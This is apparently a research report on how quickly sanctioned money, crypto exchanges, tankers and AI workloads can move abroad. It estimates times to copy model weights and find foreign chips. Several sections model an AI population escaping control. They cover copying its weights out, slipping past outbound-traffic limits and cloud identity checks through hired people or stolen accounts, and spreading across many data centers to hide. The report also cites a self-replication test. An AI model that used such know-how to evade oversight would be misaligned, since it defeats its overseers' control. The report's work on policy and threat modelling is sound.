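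The FATF reviews whether countries meet the standard, which is one of six it treats as vital for every country. According to Rietbroek, a country with poor ratings on three or more of the six may face a more rigorous review. Angola promised improvements in October 2024. A year later, the FATF still wanted it to demonstrate an effective process for applying targeted sanctions without delay (FATF, 2025). The finding includes no figure in hours or days, and a pass or fail on process is weak evidence of how long a typical freeze takes.

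The Iran sanctions give a rough measure of how fast the EU implements a freeze. The Security Council ordered its first freeze on December 23, 2006, and the EU adopted the regulation that bound European banks to carry it out, No. 423/2007, nearly four months later, on April 19, 2007. The FATF did not extend its standard to sanctions over nuclear weapons until 2012. In 2025 the EU took two days, over a weekend and after a month's notice.

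All these counts start when the target is listed. If the money belongs to a company that nobody has connected to the target, the bank has nothing to match, and the freeze can come months late even where the law works perfectly. A fast freeze can also hit the wrong people. In June 2026 the FATF revised its standard on terrorist financing to better support humanitarian work, according to the news agency ANI (2026).

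### From Garantex to Grinex

Garantex was a Moscow-based exchange where customers traded cryptocurrency, including the proceeds of ransomware. The United States first sanctioned it in April 2022, forbidding Americans to deal with it, but it kept operating for almost three more years. On March 6, 2025, authorities seized its website and froze more than $26 million, according to Willkie's *United States designates Garantex for enabling cybercriminals* (2025). The operation involved American, German and Finnish agencies. American prosecutors charged Garantex executives, and Indian police arrested one of them, according to *US Treasury re-designates Garantex crypto exchange for illicit activities* (2025).

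A successor called Grinex opened in mid-March, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the gap was probably no more than two weeks. Customers and funds moved to it. Grinex was nominally a Kyrgyz company, and it offered A7A5, a token pegged to the ruble and backed by deposits at a sanctioned Russian bank. The quick opening suggests that someone had prepared for the seizure.

The United States and Britain sanctioned Grinex in August 2025, five months after it opened. In September, ICIJ (2025), a network of investigative journalists, described a report by the exiled Russian branch of Transparency International, which found that Garantex itself was still moving clients' money through services on the messaging app Telegram.

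| Step | Date | Time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| First US sanctions on Garantex | April 2022 | |
| Seizure of Garantex's website | March 6, 2025 | 2 years 11 months |
| Opening of Grinex | Mid-March 2025 | Less than 2 weeks |
| US sanctions on Grinex | August 14, 2025 | 5 months |
| Grinex suspends operations | April 16, 2026 | 8 months |

On these dates, the exchange moved far faster than the governments. Grinex is also a closer parallel to the AI case than Russia's reserves, because its operators could set up the software again almost anywhere, but they could not replace everything else. Garantex lost the frozen money and its website, and some of its managers now risk arrest when they travel. According to The Insider, Grinex complained of "systemic pressure" from sanctions listings and blocked wallets since its launch. An exchange is useful only if other platforms accept its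 transfers, and a new name doesn't guarantee that they will keep doing so.

Grinex lasted 13 months. On April 16, 2026, it announced that hackers had stolen more than 1 billion rubles from its users and that it was suspending operations, according to Meduza's *Russia-linked crypto exchange involved in sanctions evasion suspends operations after hack* (2026). Grinex blamed foreign intelligence services, but the analytics firm Chainalysis doubted this because the thieves did not move the money as state agencies typically do, according to ThaiCERT's *Crypto Platform Grinex Shuts Down After $13.7 Million Breach* (2026). Sanctions may therefore have contributed little to the closure. Still, Grinex shut down over a loss of about $14 million, which suggests that it had few resources to cover losses.

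A7A5 had processed about $51 billion by the end of July 2025, and its reported turnover reached $100 billion by early 2026, according to The Moscow Times (2026). These figures overstate how much wealth escaped sanctions, because turnover counts the same money each time it changes hands, but they leave little doubt that the network survived the loss of its first exchange.

Governments were still pursuing that network in late 2026. In early October the United States designated A7, the payment business behind the token, as a transnational criminal organization and proposed banning certain transfers linked to it, according to The Insider's *U.S. Treasury designates fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor’s Russia-linked A7 payment network* (2026). On October 8 Britain sanctioned another payment platform, Cryptomus. In *U.K. Sanctions Cryptomus for RU Money Laundering*, Krebs (2026) reports that the platform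 renamed itself Heleket in 2025 after Canada fined it a record 176 million Canadian dollars. It operated under the new name for roughly a year before Britain acted. Its support agent denied any connection between the two, but investigators had already linked them.

Larger exchanges have more to lose. On October 29 KuCoin became the third major exchange that month to restrict users in Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Crypto Exchange KuCoin Ends Services for Users in Russia and Belarus* (2026). Sanctions can hurt even the small exchanges they don't catch, because a small exchange is worth less to its customers when the big ones refuse its business.

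### Tankers under new flags

A shipping company can move a tanker's paperwork to another country overnight, much faster than it could move the ship. When Western governments sanctioned Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, in 2022, it moved the management of much of its fleet to Sun Ship, a company in Dubai. By the time the EU sanctioned Sun Ship in February 2023, the ships had been carrying oil under the new arrangement for months. Governments have since sanctioned hundreds of individual tankers. A ship keeps the same identification number for life, so changing its name, flag or manager doesn't remove it from a sanctions list.

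A ship can change flags very quickly. In December 2025 the US Coast Guard tried to stop the Bella 1, a tanker under American sanctions, near Venezuela. The ship fled into the Atlantic, and its crew painted a Russian flag on the hull during the chase. It soon appeared in Russia's shipping register as the Marinera. Russia asked the United States to call off the pursuit, but American forces seized the ship on January 7, 2026, less than three weeks after the chase began.

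Few tankers end this way, because boarding a ship at sea is expensive and can provoke the country whose flag it flies. Most sanctioned tankers instead lose mainstream insurers and access to many ports, and their cargoes often sell at a discount because buyers take on risk too. Those costs still leave plenty of room for profit, and a government that wants the oil to flow can absorb some of them. An owner can therefore change a ship's legal identity in days and keep it earning for years, as long as some ports let it in and no navy stops it.

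## How long does it take to move an AI workload to another country?

A company that already has an AI model's weights and suitable servers abroad can probably start the model there in 10 to 20 minutes. Sending the weights of the largest open models takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit connection. Services with large databases take much longer to move. After Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, one software company took 29 hours to restore part of its service, and some customers lost data permanently.

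### Sending the weights

The time to send a file is its size divided by the speed of the connection. File sizes are measured in bytes and connection speeds in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. The 1 terabyte (TB) of a large open model's weights is therefore 8 trillion bits, which takes 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes, to send at 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second.

| Connection speed | Model weights (1 TB) | Saved training run (12 TB) | Large database (1,000 TB) |
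|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 16 minutes | 22 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 2.7 hours | 9 days |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 27 hours | 3 months |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 days | 2.5 years |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 3.7 months | 25 years |

Large data centers have connections at the top of this range, and a good office or home connection runs at about 1 gigabit per second. A saved training run is bigger than the finished model because training software stores extra numbers for each weight. One common method stores a precise copy of each weight and two running averages, a total of 12 bytes per weight, while the published version of a large model may use only one byte per weight. The database size is a round figure chosen for comparison.

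These are minimum times for files of these sizes. A transfer will take longer if other traffic shares the connection or if the disks at either end are slower than the network. A developer can shorten the transfer by compressing the model. Storing each weight with half as many bits halves the time needed to send the file, but it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

The sender can also move the data without a network, by having someone carry it on a portable drive. A passenger who takes 1 TB on a ten-hour flight moves it at an average of about 220 megabits per second, and a second drive doubles the rate.

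### Limits on outgoing traffic

A data center can slow these transfers by limiting outgoing traffic. If the machines that hold the weights can send no more than 10 megabits per second in total, stealing the weights over the network would take nine days instead of a few minutes, which would give security staff more time to notice. The same limit would slow a model trying to copy itself out.

A limit like this needn't interfere with ordinary work, because the text a model produces is tiny compared with its weights. Language models generate text in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about four characters in English. A server generating 10,000 tokens per second sends roughly 0.3 megabits per second, so about 30 such servers could share the 10-megabit-per-second limit.

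Limiting the rate of outgoing data slows theft less at a big provider. If its servers together write 10 million tokens per second, their normal output is about 320 megabits per second, which is enough to send 1 TB in seven hours. The provider would have to set limits for each group of machines and also monitor the combined total, since a thief could spread the file over many groups. Services that produce images or video need even higher limits.

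Limits on traffic also can't help once the weights are abroad. A company with customers on several continents has good reason to keep the weights in several cloud regions, so that answers arrive quickly and one failure doesn't stop the whole service. Anyone may already have downloaded an openly published model. In both cases the transfer may have happened months before any government objected, and the only remaining delay is the time it takes to start the model.

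A government might respond by ordering the company to delete its foreign copies, but it would have trouble confirming the deletion. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training creates many copies. Developers run the model on many chips at once and save many intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Surveillance of a developer may also begin after the weights have left the country.

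### Starting the model

Renting servers from a cloud company takes minutes if suitable machines are available, because the customer orders them through software and no one has to install anything. Often, none are available. In *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026), Justin Copie, who runs one of Amazon's partner companies, says people don't realize how scarce inference capacity is.

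The servers then load the weights into their chips' memory. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 1 TB of weights needs at least 13 chips. H100 servers usually hold eight chips, so the model needs two servers, each loading half the file. Loading takes 50 seconds from drives that deliver 10 gigabytes per second, or a little over eight minutes from storage that delivers 1 gigabyte per second. The software that runs the model also has to start and prepare itself for the particular chips, which can add several minutes.

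An AI agent's record of its work is mostly text. A million tokens of it take up about 4 megabytes, which even a 10-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about three seconds. The model also builds up a much larger store of intermediate results as it processes the text, but this store doesn't have to be moved because the new server can rebuild it by processing the text again.

For a large population of copies, though, the records can be larger in total than the model. All the copies can share one transfer of the weights, but each has its own records. A million agents with 4 megabytes of records each have 4 terabytes in total, which takes 53 minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. The agents could start work one by one as their records arrived.

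Finally, users have to find the service in its new location. Their computers look up the site's numerical address in a directory and store it for a period that the site's owner chooses, commonly between a minute and a day. An owner who expects to move can set a short period beforehand. Distance adds little to the wait for an AI that answers in text. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to make the round trip between Dubai and Frankfurt through a direct optical fiber, and somewhat longer on real routes, while a model may take several seconds to write its answer. An AI that acts on its own behalf may not need users to be redirected, because it can open connections to others from wherever it is.

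With a 10-gigabit connection and available servers, these steps take roughly half an hour for a very large model. If the weights are already in place, 10 to 20 minutes is a reasonable estimate. If a second copy is already running abroad, the owner only has to redirect users, a step engineers call failover, which can take a minute or two. These figures are calculations for a move that goes smoothly. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured time from a test by the research group Palisade, in which a small model took 2 hours 41 minutes to copy itself through a chain of prepared machines in four countries, including the one where it started.

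### Training runs and databases

Inference is easy to restart because the weights don't change while the model runs. If a server fails halfway through an answer, another server can start the answer over, and the user loses a few seconds.

Training constantly changes the weights, so to move a run, engineers stop it, send the latest checkpoint and the training data, and resume elsewhere. They lose whatever the cluster has computed since that checkpoint. They can shorten the wait by sending each checkpoint abroad as they save it, so that all but the last installment of the 12 TB in the table would already be there.

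The bigger obstacle is finding another cluster of similar size for the run, because clusters that large are rarely idle. Engineers would also have to adapt the software to a different network and perhaps to different chips, which could easily take longer than sending the files. Spreading training over several smaller sites would ease the problem, and Barnett notes that both leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on how to do this efficiently. For now, a state has more time to interrupt a large training run than to interrupt inference.

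Databases are difficult to move for a different reason. A bank's records change every second, so a copy that takes nine days to send is nine days out of date when it arrives. Companies deal with this by keeping a second database elsewhere and sending it every change as it happens, which lets them switch to it within minutes. Otherwise, they have to copy everything and then catch up on the changes, and the original has to keep working until they finish.

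Even businesses that seem to deal mainly in software can have a lot of data to move. Careem, a Dubai company whose app offers taxis, food delivery and payments, used to analyze 40 TB of raw activity logs a day, according to the monitoring company Dynatrace. Sending one day's logs at 10 gigabits per second would take about nine hours, many times as long as sending the weights of a large AI model. Careem could dispatch taxis without its old logs, but it would still need its accounts and payment records.

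An AI population whose only goal was to keep running could move with little more than its weights and notes. If it ran a business, it would accumulate customers, payments and records, which would slow its move much as they slow a firm's.

### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

The events of March 2026 are a rare test of how fast many companies can leave a country at once. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, opened a region in Bahrain in 2019 and one in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in 2022. AWS divides its regions into availability zones, each with one or more data centers and its own power, cooling and network. Mike Chapple, who teaches IT at the University of Notre Dame, explains in Fortune (2026) that Amazon designed its services so that losing a single data center has little effect, because others in the same zone take over.

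Iran's strikes damaged several data centers at once. The first strike came on Sunday, March 1, at 12:30 UTC, according to AWS's timing in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS initially said only that "objects" had caused "sparks and fire." Around 60 of its services failed in the region. Drones had hit two data centers in the UAE directly, and another came down close enough to a Bahrain facility to damage it. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the UAE region lost two of its three zones at the same time.

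AWS said it expected recovery to take "at least a day" (The Express Tribune, 2026). It soon stopped giving estimates and advised customers to restore their systems from backups in Europe, the United States or the Asia-Pacific region, and to direct their users there.

The best-documented move is by Kong, a company whose software manages traffic between other companies' programs. Its public log, *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), gives a time for each entry. On March 1 at 14:45 UTC, Kong traced its errors to the AWS outage in the UAE. Most of its services had recovered by 18:41, but at 20:07 the errors were back. Its engineers then tried to move the affected services to Bahrain, but critical AWS services weren't responding there either.

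At 17:36 on March 2, Kong restored enough for customers' systems to download their settings and send back reports, though customers still couldn't change the settings. This was 29 hours after the first strike and 21 and a half hours after the second round of errors. Kong spent some of that time on a destination that turned out to be damaged too. A company fleeing a legal order could make the same mistake if it moved to a neighboring country that was about to issue one too.

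Careem apparently moved its operations to other AWS regions overnight, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage*. That would be fast for a company that runs more than 800 small cooperating programs, all on AWS. But the account is second-hand, and "overnight" is much less precise than Kong's log. EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs* dates reports of Careem's outage to Tuesday, two days after the first strike, so customers may have been without the service for longer than one night. Careem could plausibly have switched in a night if it already had up-to-date copies of its data in Europe, but probably not if it had to rebuild its databases.

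EnterpriseAM, a regional news outlet, gives a smaller first-hand account in *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon*. The outlet moved its own website to an AWS region in another jurisdiction, restored the missing data by hand from computers in its office, and had the site back within days. By then Careem, the delivery company Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and the payment companies Alaan and Hubpay were also running again.

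### Who could not leave

Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and contact center were still down after those companies had recovered. Disruption at banks lasted through Wednesday, EMARKETER reports. Banks may have taken longer because they have more records than a news site and their regulators often care where those records are kept. According to TeleGeography, the customers who couldn't follow Amazon's advice included those required to keep their data in the country. A faster network would not have removed that legal obstacle.

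Others couldn't access the data they wanted to move. In the first days, AWS's main storage service was getting better at storing new data but couldn't reliably retrieve what customers had stored before the strikes. StatusGator's *AWS Middle East data center strikes* counted 92 cloud services that publicly acknowledged disruption, including Slack, the workplace messaging service. Organizations that had chosen to keep their Slack data in Dubai could still send messages, but they temporarily couldn't access older files and records, and searches failed.

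These companies had advantages that an AI population moving without permission wouldn't have. They had Amazon accounts, the means to pay, and a provider urging them to go. Most stayed with Amazon, so their programs needed fewer changes, but moving between AWS regions leaves the same American company in control of the machines. Part of what they needed was in a damaged building, whereas a company that left before an enforcement order took effect could copy everything from a working site. Kong's 29 hours is therefore a better estimate of how long an unprepared company needs when its first choice of destination fails than of how long a planned departure takes.

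### From a day to never

Repairs took far longer than the moves. About three weeks after the first strikes, drones disrupted the Bahrain region again. CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East* reports that Amazon advised customers to "continue to migrate to other locations." In April the region lost a second availability zone and went completely offline.

Amazon later said restoring normal operations in the UAE would take several months, and it suspended billing there in the meantime, Tom's Hardware reported. Some workloads there were still running normally, but Amazon urged customers to move everything they could reach and to restore the rest from backups elsewhere.

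*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS gave up on part of the data on September 15, six and a half months after the first strike. The company could no longer restore anything that customers had kept only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones. Work continued on the other two zones. In Bahrain, the damage had spread across more zones than the system was designed to withstand, and AWS promised its next update on the region for early 2027.

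By then, most customers had re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS statement quoted by Haranas. Destroying the buildings had put a cloud region out of action for at least half a year, but it ended only the workloads that had no copy elsewhere. A model whose weights were stored in two countries would have survived the loss of either site, though its owner would have needed enough spare chips at the other site to keep running it.

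## What hardware would be waiting abroad, and who controls it?

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had about as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100s, and a little over a quarter of it was outside the United States. A model can start abroad in 10 to 20 minutes only if suitable chips there are already installed, powered and free, and in 2026 most chips are busy. Ten copies of a model might fit on one server, and a customer could find one in almost any country. A million copies might need 160,000 chips, more than the largest data center in the world had at the end of 2024.

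### How many chips there are, and where

AI chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, units of capacity equal to one Nvidia H100. *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from the research group Epoch AI, converts each chip by dividing its peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. One Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at just over 15 million H100 equivalents. The 2026 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, gave 17.1 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million, a quarter of the total, which implies about 20 million worldwide at the end of 2025. These differences are within the uncertainty, since most of Epoch AI's ranges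 span a factor of two.

The total is much larger now. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom supplied Google with chips equivalent to 2 million H100s, a tenth of the total at the start of the year. If the total is growing as fast as sales, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

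Some of that capacity isn't running yet. The database counts chips on delivery, and according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, they start operating weeks or months later. Capacity is growing fast enough that about a fifth of the world's total was delivered in the past three months, so even a short delay leaves a lot of it unused.

The United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 and China about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for every other country. The American share is rising and reached 78 percent of new capacity in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, which uses the same data. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are slower on average.

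An older survey by Epoch AI put China's share at 15 percent in May 2025 and the United States' at about three-quarters. China's share may not have fallen since then, because the two estimates use different methods. The survey added up large clusters known to researchers, while the newer estimate relies on customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Both methods can miss hidden capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the cluster figures for China as lower bounds, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025.

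The newer shares imply that 5.6 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were outside the United States at the end of 2025, with about 2 million in China and 3.6 million elsewhere. If the total reaches 50 million by the end of 2026 and 22 percent of the new capacity goes abroad, as it did early in the year, about 12 million will be outside the United States.

### American owners abroad

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

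The five companies own 71 percent of the world's capacity, wherever it is, and 72 percent of the world's capacity is located in the United States, whoever owns it. American cloud companies often build in other countries, and the two figures suggest that these five have done so. If all their chips were in the United States, everyone else there would have only 1 percent of the world's capacity. Yet xAI, which SpaceX has since acquired, had about 3 percent by itself, much of it in Tennessee. The estimates are too rough to show how much the five companies have abroad, but it is probably a good part of the capacity outside the United States.

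Someone looking for chips in Ireland or Singapore may therefore have to rent them from a company in Seattle. The American government could then pressure that company even where its officials can't enter the data center, though whether it has the legal power to do so is a separate question.

The leading AI developers mostly rent their chips too. OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of theirs, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. If a government persuaded such a company to relocate, as Austria hopes to do, it would gain the staff and perhaps the weights, but other companies would still own the chips.

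### Few chips are free

Rental prices are the best public sign of how scarce chips are, because cloud companies don't publish how many they have available. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. But in May 2026, the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS.

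Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to process them. Demand had outrun supply, and customers felt the shortage. Scientific American reported in *What is the AI compute crunch* that Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowances faster at busy hours, and that OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as millions of developers took up its coding assistant.

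Chipmakers can't quickly increase production to meet demand. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips, takes two to four years to build a new plant. Its chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, and the head of the memory maker SK Hynix has said the memory shortage could last until 2030. CNAS also reports that chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest constraint on most companies' expansion.

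The shortage affects a newcomer differently depending on how it rents chips. Large customers sign multi-year contracts, and OpenAI reportedly gets most of its computing this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Even when a chip under such a contract is idle, nobody else can rent it unless the cloud company or the customer offers it.

Customers can also rent by the hour without a contract, and a population that had to move quickly would need to do this. The podcast SuperDataScience described hourly access to H100s at Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "genuinely unreliable" for anyone who hadn't reserved capacity. A podcast is weak evidence, but this description is consistent with the rental prices and with what Amazon's partner Justin Copie said about inference capacity after the Gulf strikes.

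Cloud companies sell some spare capacity at a discount, on condition that they can take it back at short notice. Amazon gives two minutes' warning, which is long enough to send an agent's records elsewhere but usually too short to start a large model on a new server. A population of agents that relied on this capacity would therefore need backup servers ready at all times.

Still, busy chips aren't necessarily out of reach. Epoch AI finds that the top AI labs leave a lot of the world's AI computing to others. Some of it is used to choose advertisements or recommend videos, and some serves smaller cloud customers. A newcomer could get some of those chips by outbidding their current users. CNAS expects rich companies to absorb the higher prices while academic researchers drop out. Scarcity therefore limits someone who needs thousands of servers tonight more than someone who can pay above the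 market price and wait a few weeks.

Chips in storage don't help anyone move quickly, because they can't run a model until someone installs them in a data center. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026), citing Reuters, described about 600,000 Nvidia H200s in storage in Hong Kong in late 2026, whose owners were waiting for Beijing to allow large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so these chips amount to more than a tenth of all the capacity that existed outside the United States at the end of 2025.

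### Accounts, payment and identity checks

A company moving its own model can use its existing cloud account, but a thief or an AI acting without permission has to open an account, take over someone else's, or break into machines directly.

Opening an ordinary account with a large cloud company usually takes an email address, a phone number and a payment card. But new customers typically start with an allowance of zero for the most powerful AI chips and have to request an increase, which gives the company a chance to ask who they are and what they want to do. Some smaller rental marketplaces ask for little beyond an email address and accept cryptocurrency, but they have far fewer chips.

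In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making these checks stricter by requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, including names, addresses, means of payment and internet addresses. The proposal also covered foreign companies that resell American cloud services, since customers could otherwise avoid the checks by renting through them.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute used a set of tasks called RepliBench to test some of the skills an AI would need to copy itself without help. The models could rent cloud servers and start programs on them, but they struggled with identity checks. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026 likewise judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed to escape human control, though those abilities were improving. Newer models have since surpassed the ones behind both assessments,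 so the assessments probably understate what AI could do at the end of 2026.

An identity check is also a weaker barrier than these results suggest, because an AI doesn't have to pass one itself. It could pay a person to open the account, or work through a company with a real director. Criminals have long used stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency at the owners' expense, and an AI could run copies of itself this way until someone noticed the charges. The small model in the Palisade test needed no account because it hacked into the machines.

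These methods work better for a few servers than for many. If a population needed 20,000 servers and could get ten on each account without attracting attention, it would need 2,000 accounts. Each account would need its own plausible customer and means of payment, and a cloud company that caught one could look for others used in similar ways. Ordering all the servers through one company would involve salespeople, a credit check and probably a large deposit.

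### Room for a million copies

Suppose that a server with eight H100s can run 50 copies of a model at once. A million copies then need 20,000 servers, or 160,000 chips. That is about 4 percent of the capacity outside the United States, using the AI Index's total of 17.1 million and the older estimate that a quarter of it was abroad. The newer figures lower the share, and a different number of copies per server changes it much more:

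| Copies per server | Chips for a million copies | Share of 4.3 million (AI Index total, older split) | Share of 5.6 million (end of 2025, newer split) | Share of 12 million (projection for end of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 800,000 | 19% | 14% | 7% |
| 50 | 160,000 | 4% | 3% | 1.3% |
| 500 | 16,000 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

The calculation treats each chip as one H100-equivalent and assumes all the copies work at the same time. It also assumes the model fits in one server, so a 1 TB model would have to be compressed first. At half its size, it would take up 500 GB of the server's 640 GB of memory and leave 140 GB for the copies' work.

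The number of copies that fit depends largely on that remaining memory, which has to hold each copy's intermediate results. DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model designed to keep these results unusually small, needs about 70 kilobytes per token. Fifty copies sharing 140 gigabytes could each hold about 40,000 tokens, or some 30,000 words. Ten copies could each hold 200,000 tokens, enough for a long programming job.

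Five hundred copies would have only 4,000 tokens each, which is very little for an agent with a complicated task. But agents spend much of their time waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply, and the server could move the stores of waiting copies out of its chips' memory and bring them back later. A server might host 500 copies this way, with only a fraction working at any moment.

Speed matters less in this range. When 50 copies share a server that writes 10,000 tokens per second, each writes 200 per second, much faster than anyone reads. With 500 copies, each writes 20 per second.

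The shares in the table are small, but they are shares of all chips abroad, most of which are already in use. Running a million copies at the end of 2025, at 50 per server, would have required about 3 percent of foreign capacity to be free at once, with owners willing to rent it out. If 1 percent had been free, there would have been room for 350,000 copies. The evidence of scarcity suggests that either share would be hard to find at short notice, but it doesn't rule out finding it.

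Money is a smaller obstacle than it looks. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, 160,000 of them cost $9.6 million a day, or 40 cents an hour for each copy. Copies that could do paid work would easily earn that, provided they found customers and could receive payments.

### Where they would fit

A hundred copies at 50 per server need two servers. xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis had 200,000 chips and drew 300 megawatts in March 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). At the same power per chip, two eight-chip servers draw about 24 kilowatts, which an ordinary office building can supply. Almost every country with a data center has room for them, and an inspector would have little reason to notice them among thousands of similar machines.

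A million copies at the same density would draw about 240 megawatts, and few single sites could hold them. According to Epoch AI, the largest data center had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and 200,000 in February 2025, so no known site was big enough until early 2025. The largest site's capacity has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and sites big enough for a million copies have become less unusual. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. That averages about half a percent per site, which was probably around 200,000 H100-equivalents by then. A few giant sites raise that average, and many of the largest are American.

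Data centers outside the United States can be much smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data center in Horinger, in China's Inner Mongolia region, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Under plans from 2025, Colossus 2 would have about 1.4 million H100-equivalents. If Colossus 2 has reached that size, Horinger has around 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 600,000 copies if it did nothing else.

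The copies wouldn't have to stay together. Training needs fast connections between chips, but each server in this example runs the model independently, so 20,000 servers could be spread over 200 data centers with 100 in each. Spreading out would help the copies hide and reduce their losses when one site closed. But they would need many more operators with free machines, and would have to pass or avoid each operator's checks.

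A small country has little room for a large population of AI copies, even if its government is willing to host them. A country with 1 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025 had about 200,000 H100-equivalents, and a million copies would have used four-fifths of them. Its banks, universities and companies would have had to give up most of the AI they relied on. China could have hosted a million copies by giving up about 8 percent of its capacity.

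Owners can make room in the same way. Google had 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and could have held a million copies by giving up about 3 percent of them, although it would have had to use sites in several countries, including the United States. Neither Google nor the Chinese government would have had to search the rental market or pass an identity check. The shortage of free chips is therefore a serious obstacle to copies that move without permission, but a much smaller one when a large owner or a government with plenty of chips wants the move to happen.

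The hardware needed to run an AI population of fixed size is also falling quickly. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* compares that 4.6-fold growth in the world's ability to run AI agents with 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. Newer chips have improved at inference faster than their peak speeds suggest, so the same raw capacity now supports about 1.8 times as many copies. On that basis, the million copies that needed 160,000 H100-equivalents would need about 90,000 a year later, less than 1 percent of the capacity projected outside the United States for the end of 2026. Paying customers may use the extra capacity before any such population seeks it.

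## How fast can new computing capacity be created in a chosen country?

When a country has too few available chips, anyone who wants to run AI there has to bring in more and find a building, cooling and electricity for them. Large AI data centers typically take 16 to 27 months from clearing the land to running the first chips, although xAI took less than eight at Colossus 2. A new connection to the American grid takes four years on average. Chips can cross a border much faster. Smugglers brought roughly 40,000 H100-equivalents a month into China in 2025.

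### Dating construction from satellite images

Companies seldom publish exactly when they started building or how much capacity is running, so Epoch AI estimates both from satellite images. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, free low-resolution images show when builders clear land and finish roofs. Analysts then buy sharper images and count the fans and chillers outside each building. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the size of the cooling system shows roughly how much power the chips can draw, and therefore how many there can be. The analysts check their estimates against permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

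The count starts with the first visible land clearing or construction. The start of operation is harder to see from above. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is complete, or later if cooling or power equipment is still missing, so some of its dates could easily be wrong by a month or two.

The dates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, *Huawei Horinger* and *Amazon Ridgeland*.

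| Site | Land clearing | First operation | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | February 2025 | October 2025 | Just under 8 months |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | May 2024 | September 2025 | 16 months |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 months |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | June 2025 | December 2026 (estimate) | 18 months |
| Horinger, China | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 months |
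| Ridgeland, Mississippi | February 2024 | May 2026 | 27 months |

The Abu Dhabi estimate relies on an image from November 2025, and a similar data center in nearby Ajman is more than a year late.

At Colossus 2, xAI started with an existing building on the site and put its gas turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. The first phase had 278,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run about 1.7 million AI copies at 50 copies per eight-chip server. xAI's earlier Colossus data center reportedly took 122 days to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

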